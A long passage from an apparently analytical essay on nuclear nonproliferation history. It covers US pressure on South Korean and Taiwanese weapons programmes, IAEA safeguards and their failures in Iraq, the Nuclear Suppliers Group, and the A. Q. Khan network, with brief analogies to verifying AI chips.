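Project 890 continued for almost a year after the French contract ended, until Park suspended it in December 1976. Hayes and Moon attribute the suspension primarily to American demonstrations that the United States would fight for South Korea. In August 1975 the US defence secretary met Park, and they agreed that their forces could cope with a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over a poplar tree at the border. The United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers where North Korean radar would detect them while its troops cut the tree down, a much larger response than Park had expected.

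American officials were also making stronger threats, now telling their Korean counterparts that the programme endangered the alliance itself, which Habib and Lord had avoided saying a year earlier. The CIA thought the project's poor results also made it easier for Park to abandon.

Some historians believe that Park was willing to give up the programme in return for enough concessions. In June 1975 he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection, which sounds as if he was bargaining. The State Department's own science bureau thought that he might not have firmly decided to build a bomb. If he was only bargaining, American pressure prevented less than it seems to have. It is hard to tell, because he would have signed the French contract whether he wanted the bomb or a better alliance.

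But later events suggest American protection mattered a great deal. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons and a combat division from South Korea. Within months Korean officials and newspapers were openly discussing a bomb, and in September the missile engineers went back to work. In mid-1978 the CIA found no weapons design under way, though it thought some of the permitted research kept the option open. Carter dropped his withdrawal plan in 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power soon afterwards, scrapped what was left of the programme because he needed American recognition.

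In mid-1975, Jan Lodal and David Elliott of Kissinger's staff had warned him that even if Washington stopped the plant, South Korea's basic reasons for wanting nuclear weapons would remain. In another version of their memo, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, they expected North Korea to press its own allies for a similar capability if the South started building.

### Taiwan promises and starts again

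Taiwan began its nuclear programme after China tested a bomb in 1964. *Taiwan's Nuclear History* (Thinking Taiwan) cites a CIA estimate that linked the test directly to the founding of the Chungshan Institute, the military laboratory that first housed the work. In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada. It was similar to the one India used, and its spent fuel was well suited to making weapons plutonium. By 1974 the CIA believed that Taipei was running the programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years (Taipei Times, 1999).

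In September 1976, after the IAEA had found signs of work on weapons material, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo pledged that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel. Carter's administration then tried to check that he was keeping his word, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016), but he was not. Documents in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* show the State Department demanding that Taiwan's nuclear research institute switch from work useful for weapons to work useful for power stations. Chiang agreed, but in the late summer of 1978 an American team monitoring the institute saw signs of a secret enrichment programme. Chiang again promised that Taiwan did not intend to develop nuclear weapons.

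The Carnegie Endowment (2007) describes these three years of secret pressure as an "incomplete success". Taiwan could hardly refuse American demands openly, because it had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, was about to lose American diplomatic recognition, and used American reactors in its power stations. So it agreed each time and continued its nuclear work more discreetly.

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, brought this to an end when he left for the United States in January 1988 with evidence of the reprocessing work. Chiang, by then president, died within days, and Washington pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the research reactor and give up reprocessing, which he did. Accounts differ on how much of the programme was left to stop. The *Taipei Times* credits the defection with halting the whole programme,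 while the National Security Archive treats 1988 as a brief quarrel over reprocessing.

Taiwan and South Korea may have behaved differently because of what Washington offered in exchange for compliance. South Korea kept American troops and a defence treaty. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the beginning of 1980 but continued to sell it arms. Taiwan therefore had as much reason as South Korea to obey but less reason to lose interest in the bomb, and Washington had to keep watching it for another decade. Two countries are too few to prove this, but South Korea's behaviour when Carter planned to withdraw American troops also fits the explanation.

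### Why successful threats are hard to see

Taiwan and South Korea might be exceptions, since several other countries that the United States punished for nuclear work built bombs anyway. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that this record is misleading because it leaves out the governments that never started a weapons program.

His reasoning is that leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before they begin. A government should hold back if

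*p × L > B*

where *p* is the chance that Washington will really cut off its support, *L* is what the country would then lose, and *B* is what the bomb is worth to its leaders after its ordinary costs. A country that depends on American trade, loans and troops has a large *L*. A security guarantee works on both sides of the comparison, because it makes the bomb less valuable and gives Washington something more to take away.

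Suppose twelve governments want nuclear weapons. Ten depend on the United States and drop the idea, while the other two go ahead despite sanctions. Someone who studies only the sanctions Washington imposed will find two failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions stopped ten of the twelve programmes.

Miller tested the argument using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law and the United States began to impose them regularly. He finds that from then on sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but failed to halt programmes already under way. Only insulated, inward-looking governments still pursued weapons.

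South Korea and Taiwan seem to break Miller's rule, since both had started before they stopped. Miller argues in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat can also stop a programme in progress if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Park's staff fit this description well. Hayes and Moon report that the staff looked at Israel, which kept receiving American military aid while Washington suspected it of developing a bomb, and concluded that the Americans would eventually tolerate a Korean bomb too.

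It is harder to say how much of the restraint came from the threat of American sanctions. American forces often protected the countries with the most to lose from sanctions, so those countries also had less need of a bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began to restrict sensitive exports in the same years that Congress was passing its sanctions laws, so either could explain a fall in new programmes after the late 1970s.

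The Israeli example also shows that a state's dependence on a patron makes no difference if the patron will not exploit it. This kind of pressure also fails against a state that is not dependent, such as North Korea, which had no American loans or troops to lose. The Carnegie Endowment drew the same lesson in 2007, when it saw little in the Taiwanese case to suggest that Washington would succeed quickly with Iran. AI developers would be open to such pressure only if they relied on a supplier, such as a chip maker, that they could not replace.

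### Whether South Korea's restraint will last

South Korea now faces a nuclear-armed North, and in recent years polls have found that most South Koreans support having their own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that the country might build them if the threat grew. That April, in much the same exchange as in the 1970s, the United States promised Seoul a larger voice in American nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT.

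The conditions have changed, though. In 1974 American analysts thought South Korea would need until 1980 to make a bomb. The shortest estimate Burr gathered in 2017 was six to nine months, and the longest was about eighteen, so allies would have far less time to notice a programme and argue about it. South Korea also builds and exports reactors now, so offering it a loan to buy one would no longer be an effective inducement. It still imports its uranium, and Hayes and Moon expect that Australia, Canada and the United States would cut off supplies of uranium or enrichment services if it built a weapon.

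Seoul might doubt that Washington would carry out a threat of sanctions. Washington's recent experience of nuclear sanctions comes mostly from adversaries such as Iran and North Korea. For a case involving countries that were not adversaries, Highsmith (2023) goes back to the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. Sanctions on South Korea would weaken an ally that the United States wants against both North Korea and China. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect Washington to find it harder to make and keep nonproliferation deals, and to have to "pay more" for the ones it gets.

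## What inspectors missed in Iraq

South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States, so Washington had leverage over them once it learned what they were doing. Iraq had no such patron, and in the 1980s it hid its work much better. It had ratified the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in 1972, so IAEA inspectors were visiting its main nuclear centre throughout the years it was trying to build a bomb.

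### Israel's attack on Osirak

Iraq's nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, south-east of Baghdad. It had a small Soviet research reactor, and in the mid-1970s Iraq ordered a much larger one, later known as Osirak, from France. Iraq declared Osirak to the IAEA, French engineers built it, and France was to supply the highly enriched uranium to fuel it.

Israel's government believed that the real purpose of Iraq's Osirak reactor was to make plutonium. An operator can leave natural uranium next to a reactor's core until some of it becomes plutonium, then remove it for reprocessing. Iraq had bought a lot of natural uranium although it had no power reactors to use it in. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak before it started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and pointed out that the IAEA had found Iraq's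 safeguards satisfactory.

Roger Richter, an American who resigned from the IAEA's inspectorate that month, told the US Senate that this finding meant little. He said inspectors would have come only a few times a year, with notice, and Iraq could have removed the extra uranium before each visit. The agency answered that Iraq could not have made a bomb's worth of plutonium in this way without inspectors noticing. Because Israel destroyed the reactor, nobody found out who was right.

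There is a longer-running dispute about whether the attack slowed Iraq down. The attack's defenders point out that Iraq lost its quickest route to plutonium, that France never rebuilt the reactor, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer partly disagrees, arguing that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one. Within months he released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar went on to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. But she also thinks enrichment was harder and slower than the plutonium route Israel had closed.

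I find this fairly convincing, though it depends partly on the memories of Iraqi scientists, who had reason to describe their work before 1981 as innocent. Saddam might also have decided to use Osirak for weapons later, perhaps during his long war with Iran. The effect on inspections is much clearer. Iraq replaced the declared reactor it had lost, which had French staff on site, with plants that it told nobody about.

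### Secret work beside the inspected buildings

Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium and relied mainly on the calutron, a machine that uses a magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but gave them up after the war because other methods were far cheaper. Much of the design was public, and few people abroad expected anyone to use calutrons again.

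Iraqi engineers developed the calutrons at Tuwaitha itself. Baker notes that the secret programme used buildings next to the declared ones. Iraq then began installing production machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and started building a second plant further north.

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year. Their Iraqi hosts took them to the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and they confirmed that it was still there. The hidden programme did not need to take any of it, because Iraq was extracting uranium from its own phosphate deposits, so there was no shortage in the declared stock to alert inspectors. Comprehensive agreements do not require states to keep accounts for uranium mines and mills.

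Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than twenty.

After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspections on the Security Council's terms, which gave the IAEA far wider powers than it had in any other country. Even with these powers, the IAEA needed help to find the calutrons. An Iraqi defector told the Americans about them, and in June 1991 inspectors acting on American intelligence went to a military site near Falluja. They photographed trucks driving off with the equipment while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

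Iraq had built a large nuclear programme and, Baker writes, "nearly made nuclear weapons". But the IAEA later found no sign that it had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, so its calutrons, the machines it used to enrich uranium, probably needed some more years to produce enough for a bomb.

Iraq's faster option was to take the highly enriched uranium that inspectors were already checking. Its research reactor fuel contained roughly enough for one bomb. After the invasion of Kuwait brought a hostile coalition to its border, the government planned to seize this fuel and hoped to have a weapon by the spring of 1991. Baker reports that Iraq cancelled the plan because coalition bombing had accidentally destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Outsiders learned the details only in 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected.

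The inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit. But detection is useful only if other governments have time to act on it, and Iraq was trying to finish a bomb before they could.

### How inspectors check a declared stock

It is hard to steal from a stock that inspectors check, even if they measure only a small part of it. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each. A government that wants 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity, would have to empty ten cans and refill them with something that looks right. The inspectors then measure the contents of some cans chosen at random.

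If *r* of the *N* cans are false and the inspectors measure *n* of them, each false can has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The government gets away with it only if all *r* false cans escape, so the inspectors' chance of catching at least one is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

With *N* = 1,000 and *r* = 10, measuring 100 cans gives a 65 percent chance of detection. A 90 percent chance requires measuring about 206 cans, and a 95 percent chance about 259. Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

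The government could instead take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. With so many false cans, inspectors need to measure only about 23 to have a 90 percent chance of picking one, but their instruments must be able to detect that a can is a tenth short. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a smaller random sample.

The formula also shows why the significant quantity matters so much. If inspectors planned around 4 kilograms, the figure that the US Department of Energy uses, a government would have to empty only five cans, and the inspectors would need to measure about 370 of them for the same 90 percent chance. (The arithmetic would be the same for a register of AI chips.)

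### Why sampling cannot find a hidden site

All this depends on *N*, which comes from the state's own declaration. Inspectors cannot sample a can that the state left off its list. Measuring every gram that Iraq declared would have revealed any theft of that material, but it could not have led inspectors to Tarmiya, which Iraq had not declared.

Searching the country at random would not have helped either. Iraq covers about 438,000 square kilometres. If a hidden plant fits within one square kilometre and inspectors search 1,000 a year, they have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding it each year. They would have to search about 394,000 square kilometres to have a 90 percent chance.

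So inspectors need a reason to look in a particular place. Occasionally they find one in the declared material. If a state's nuclear waste contains less plutonium than it should, for example, the state may have an undeclared reprocessing plant. The IAEA also does its own research, and Xinhua reports that in 2025 the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples. But a satellite image of an ordinary-looking factory is not much use to an analyst who has no reason to suspect the factory.

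In practice, the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, which can recruit spies, intercept messages and track purchases. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips. The fourth country was Iraq, where the IAEA had its special powers after the war. He found no country where the IAEA's normal procedures had led it to the site.

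Intelligence agencies are not obliged to share what they know with the IAEA, and they sometimes share it late. Western agencies did not tell the IAEA that a building in the Syrian desert was a reactor until after Israel bombed it in 2007. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

Intelligence agencies can also suspect a weapons programme that doesn't exist. Having missed most of Iraq's programme in the 1980s, American agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding it. IAEA inspectors returned, visited the suspect sites and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of this. The inspectors were right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Baker suggests that it is useful to send inspectors to a site an intelligence agency already knows about because other countries are more likely to believe them. The Iraqi case adds another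 reason, which is that the agency may be wrong.

### The Additional Protocol

Baker collects several explanations from experts for why the original system left such a large gap, although he warns that they usually give little evidence. The negotiators of the early 1970s seem to have expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants. They also thought that most countries would find it too difficult to build a complete set of nuclear plants on their own. Letting inspectors go wherever they liked was politically unacceptable, and in any case the IAEA had no good method for finding hidden sites.

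Iraq disproved the first of these assumptions, and member states then pushed the IAEA to look for hidden plants as well as check declared ones. The agency decided that its existing agreements already allowed it to ask for the designs of new facilities earlier and to take environmental samples, neither of which it had been doing. To take a sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material, which enrichment plants tend to leave behind.

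The IAEA had also always been entitled to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. But governments generally thought this appropriate only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation. Special inspections were therefore of little use for finding such evidence, and the IAEA has rarely requested one.

Anything beyond this needed the states' consent. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model text for the Additional Protocol, which each government then had to decide whether to adopt. A state that adopts it must tell the agency about:

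- its uranium mines and mills
- factories that make equipment such as centrifuges
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
- all the buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility

Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country. If the state cannot give them access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them another way, such as letting them sample nearby.

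If these rules had applied in the 1980s, Iraq would have had to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha and let inspectors in, or lie about them and risk a visit at short notice. That would have made the early work on calutrons much harder to hide. Tarmiya was a separate site, so inspectors would still have needed a reason to go there.

In return for accepting the protocol, a state gets fewer inspections of its declared nuclear activities once the IAEA is satisfied that it has no hidden ones. This is because material diverted from declared sites is less useful to a state with no secret plant to process it in. Iraq brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2012. But a government with something to hide can refuse the protocol, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to catch governments like Saddam's.

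### How good the detection record is

Baker, citing Bleek, counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

At declared sites, the inspectors' record looks excellent. Baker finds no case in which a state attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. There were much smaller violations, including in Yugoslavia and South Korea. Iraq secretly irradiated undeclared uranium in its safeguarded Soviet reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium from the uranium. Baker relies on finding no mention of a larger diversion in the many sources he read, so he could have missed one that nobody has made public. The record also reflects a good deal of luck, since Iraq planned to take enough material for a bomb and dropped the plan only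 because of the bombing.

The IAEA has a poor record of finding hidden sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, and the agency did not notice. It also missed South Korea's purchases abroad and weapons research in Yugoslavia. North Korea is the exception, because the first inspections there showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

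These failures all happened under the older kind of agreement. As Baker says, the combination of a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol has had no known major failures, but it has hardly been tested. He knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under a protocol. The only state he counts as pursuing weapons under a protocol is Iran. Inspectors did detect undeclared activities there, but by November 2026 Iran was refusing to let them into an enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

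The clean record is weak evidence that the protocol deters cheating, though it may do so, because a government planning a secret plant has a good reason not to adopt the protocol. The same selection effect makes the NPT's own record hard to interpret.

The agency is also slow to conclude that a country has nothing hidden. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating whether there were undeclared materials or activities in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force. The pandemic does not explain this, since the figure for 2019 was 62 of 131. It had not improved much by 2024, when the figure was 61 of 137.

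The latest Safeguards Statement covers 2025. As the Egyptian news site El Balad reports it, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and reached these conclusions about those with comprehensive agreements:

| Type of agreement | States | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; evaluation of undeclared material and activities continues |
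| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for states with little or no nuclear activity | 11 | No conclusion |

An open evaluation means only that the IAEA has not yet seen enough to rule out hidden activities, and many of the countries in this position are ones nobody suspects. Still, 63 of 138 countries, or 46 percent, had open evaluations, almost exactly the same share as for 2021. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 countries, well under half of those with a comprehensive agreement.

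The IAEA does this work on a small budget, which Baker puts at about $150 million for verification in 2022. The agency now inspects more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, so it has a little over $100,000 a year for each. More money would let inspectors measure more cans and buy more satellite images, and might shorten the list of open evaluations. It would do less to reduce the agency's dependence on foreign intelligence, because member states are unlikely to let the IAEA run spies.

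## Export controls and stolen designs in India, Pakistan and the Khan network

IAEA inspectors could visit Iraq's main nuclear centre, but they had no right to inspect CIRUS, the research reactor near Bombay that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. Canada agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, so it relied on India's promise in the agreement to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana).

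On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing this plutonium under the Thar Desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase sounded less strange then, because American and Soviet engineers were studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals or release natural gas, but a device built for such work could also be used as a weapon. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the US embassy in New Delhi, recalled that Washington had objected to such an explosion in writing in 1970. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. India never accepted that its promise ruled out peaceful explosions.

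India's test surprised Washington despite earlier warnings. In January 1972 State Department analysts wrote that India could probably hide its preparations, because American intelligence was giving them little priority. That August a formal estimate put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Officials then wrote a study of ways to discourage a test, but it sat on Kissinger's desk. Acting on it might not have helped much, because the United States had no troops in India that it could threaten to withdraw, and the US embassy thought outsiders could do nothing to change India's nuclear policy.

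Canada responded to the test by cutting off reactor fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union supplied them instead. By then India had the reactor, a plant to separate the plutonium and people who knew how to run both. It did not decide to build an arsenal until the 1980s, so other countries had years to stop it but failed.

### Rules for sellers

A supplier acting alone could be replaced, as Canada was, so the United States tried to get the main suppliers to act together. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group to a discussion between Kissinger and his planning staff in July 1974. The first seven members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

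The Americans, British and Canadians wanted to require "full-scope safeguards", under which a country could buy nuclear goods only if it opened all its nuclear activities to inspection, including those at facilities it had built itself. France, which had not joined the NPT, refused because it thought tying exports to the treaty was discriminatory.

The group's 1978 guidelines therefore required less. A buyer without nuclear weapons had to let inspectors check the goods, protect them from theft, get consent before passing them on and promise not to use them in any nuclear explosion. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. But a country could still buy a reactor under inspection while building an uninspected one next to it.

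The full group did not meet for more than thirteen years after September 1977. France worried that further meetings would offend developing countries, which saw the group as a cartel. President Carter's administration cared most about reprocessing and had already persuaded the French to cancel a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the administration had put off the question of full-scope safeguards.

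The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to meet again in 1991. According to the group, much of that programme had consisted of buying industrial goods that were not on its export control list and using them to build listed equipment. In 1992 the group added a second list for these dual-use goods. France joined the NPT the same year, and the group finally agreed to require full-scope safeguards.

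A company in a member country that wants to export a machine now has to apply to its own government. What happens next depends on the machine:

- If it is specially made for nuclear use, it is on the "trigger list". The buyer's government must give formal assurances, and a buyer without nuclear weapons must have all its nuclear activities under inspection.
- If it also has ordinary industrial uses, it may be on the dual-use list. Officials then have to judge whether they believe the buyer's stated purpose.
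- If it is on neither list, it still needs a licence if it may be intended for work on a nuclear explosive. The group added this "catch-all" rule in 2004.

A government that refuses a dual-use sale tells the other members, which are supposed to consult that government before approving a similar sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a buyer that Germany had refused could place the same order in Italy.

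The group cannot itself block a sale, because its guidelines are not legally binding and each of its 48 member governments makes its own licensing decisions. It also cannot list everything that might help to make a bomb. Before adding a dual-use item, members ask whether countries seeking weapons have tried to buy it, how many suppliers there are and whether controls would make any difference. A British official said in 1979 that if officials treated every order for such goods as suspect, they would seriously damage exports, but if they accepted every reasonable explanation, some of the goods would end up in weapons programmes.

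The group's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. In 2008 the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. No member blocked the exemption, although the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* reports that some were reluctant and that the United States pressed for it.

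Members may now supply India's inspected civilian plants if they regularly report the transfers they approve. Supporters of the deal argued that it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that imported uranium would leave India more of its own for weapons. The exemption also showed other governments that the penalty for building a bomb might not last. India had to wait 34 years for it, but a government that badly wants nuclear weapons may accept such a delay.

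China has tested the rules in a different way. After joining the group in 2004, it built more reactors in Pakistan, which also lacks full-scope safeguards. China argued that an older contract covered them.

### Whether nuclear assistance leads to weapons

India's first device came out of a civilian project. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely in general, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the chances. He argues that the help makes a bomb easier to build, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one.

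*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. More than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor started up in the 1950s. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began after they had an energy programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). A power programme makes a bomb easier to build, but Miller argues that it also attracts foreign monitoring and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

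The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts civilian agreements, which can cover research reactors like CIRUS that supply no electricity, while Miller counts energy programmes. The causation in Fuhrmann's result may also run partly in reverse, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements. Even if he is right about the cause, most of the help cannot have led to weapons, since Bleek counts only sixteen weapons programmes.

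Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, published replies to Fuhrmann. Kroenig's own research concerns a narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, finds that states that receive it are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He describes a chain of such transfers:

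| Supplier | Recipient | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China | 1958–1960 |
| France | Israel | 1958–1965 |
| China | Pakistan | 1981–1986 |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya and North Korea | 1987–2002 |

In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French tests. By 1967 Israel had a bomb. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for similar help, but both refused, and Egypt still has no nuclear weapons.

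One objection is that suppliers choose whom to help. Moscow helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be able to defend itself. A supplier with such motives will probably pick a country that is determined to build the bomb and has a fair chance of succeeding. Some recipients might therefore have built it without help, though more slowly.

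The sample is also tiny. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, Kroenig counts three as having received sensitive assistance. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out that Kroenig's definition leaves out Britain, whose scientists worked on the American bomb project during the war while the US government more or less accepted that this would lead to a British bomb. Including Britain would raise the count to four.

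Still, Kroenig's argument seems stronger than Fuhrmann's, because the French reactor and the Chinese weapon design went directly into the recipients' weapons programmes. It also suggests that export controls can stop a company from selling to a suspicious customer but are little use when a government wants its customer to have the bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules did not apply to any of the first three transfers in the table, because the Soviet and French help came before the group existed and China did not join until 2004.

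### What Khan took and what Pakistan still needed

Pakistan's bomb began with a theft. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch company that did research for Urenco. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enterprise, enriches uranium for power stations using gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant needs thousands connected together.

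Khan had access to secret designs partly because his employers asked him to translate technical documents. After India's test, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. According to Stewart, he gave Pakistan the centrifuge designs in 1974 and returned there in 1975 to run the enrichment programme.

The stolen designs saved Pakistan years of research, but it still needed well over a decade to build a bomb, even with strong political support and a programme director who had worked in the industry he was copying. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978 and probably its first weapon in the late 1980s, though Kroenig puts it at 1990.

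Khan also knew which European companies supplied Urenco, and he bought from them. He mostly avoided purpose-made nuclear equipment, which was already under export controls, and ordered uncontrolled industrial goods instead. In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary uses that also drive centrifuges. British officials correctly concluded that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, but they did not ban inverter exports until late 1978. The Department of Trade doubted that a ban would work and worried about its effect on other trade.

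A ban by one country was not much use if others kept selling. The suppliers' group was no longer meeting, so Britain approached governments one at a time. It began with five countries that it believed made suitable inverters, then approached six more that might be able to make them. It was wary of asking the Soviet Union, which it thought might use the issue to draw Pakistan closer to Moscow. The Americans were also pressing Pakistan's suppliers, but mainly about reprocessing, which was not the route Pakistan was taking. Some countries imposed controls, but slowly and on different goods. Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated these controls if it had kept meeting.

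It is hard to say how much all this delayed Pakistan. When it could no longer buy complete inverters, it bought components and assembled them. China's help was probably more important. China provided a weapon design, highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Pressure on Pakistan also weakened after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army.

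### From buying to selling

From the late 1980s, Khan used the network that had bought parts for Pakistan to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran and North Korea eventually enriched uranium on a large scale, but Libya never did.

In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without his government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many people doubt that he could have shipped centrifuges abroad without the army's help, particularly to North Korea, which was supplying Pakistan with missiles at the time. Kroenig treats the transfers as acts of the Pakistani state.

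The network exposed a weakness in the suppliers' rules. It arranged for centrifuge parts to be made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group. But it also used businessmen and workshops in Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey, all of which had joined by 2000. Workers who make one metal part may not know what it is for, and an official reading its export papers has even less information.

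In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states, including those outside the suppliers' group, to control exports that could contribute to nuclear weapons. This closed a gap in the law, though some governments still lack the staff to check what their factories export.

### What Libya made of its purchases

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but kept trying to get a bomb. In 2004, after Libya had given up the programme, IAEA inspectors reconstructed its history and reported that a foreign engineer had spent most of the 1980s trying to develop a centrifuge there. When he left in 1992, Libya still had no working centrifuge.

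Libya then turned to Khan, whose network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200 in 1997. Libya did not test a single machine successfully until October 2000. By April 2002 it had connected nine, but it soon moved them to another site for fear of discovery. It told the inspectors that it had never enriched any uranium.

Libya had meanwhile ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Large numbers of components began to arrive in late 2002, but the rotors, the parts that spin, were missing. The network had also sold Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libyan officials said they had nobody competent to evaluate the documents and would have had to ask the supplier for help.

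In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port. Inspectors there found containers of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it let American and British teams remove the equipment.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this decision to intense international pressure. Officials in George W. Bush's administration gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq, which began in the same month as Libya's secret talks with Britain and the United States. Others point out that Muammar Gaddafi had been trying for years to end the sanctions that followed the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. The ship must have made it harder for him to keep bargaining over a programme he had not fully admitted to. Most of what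 he had bought was still in boxes, so he also had less to give up than Pakistan would have.

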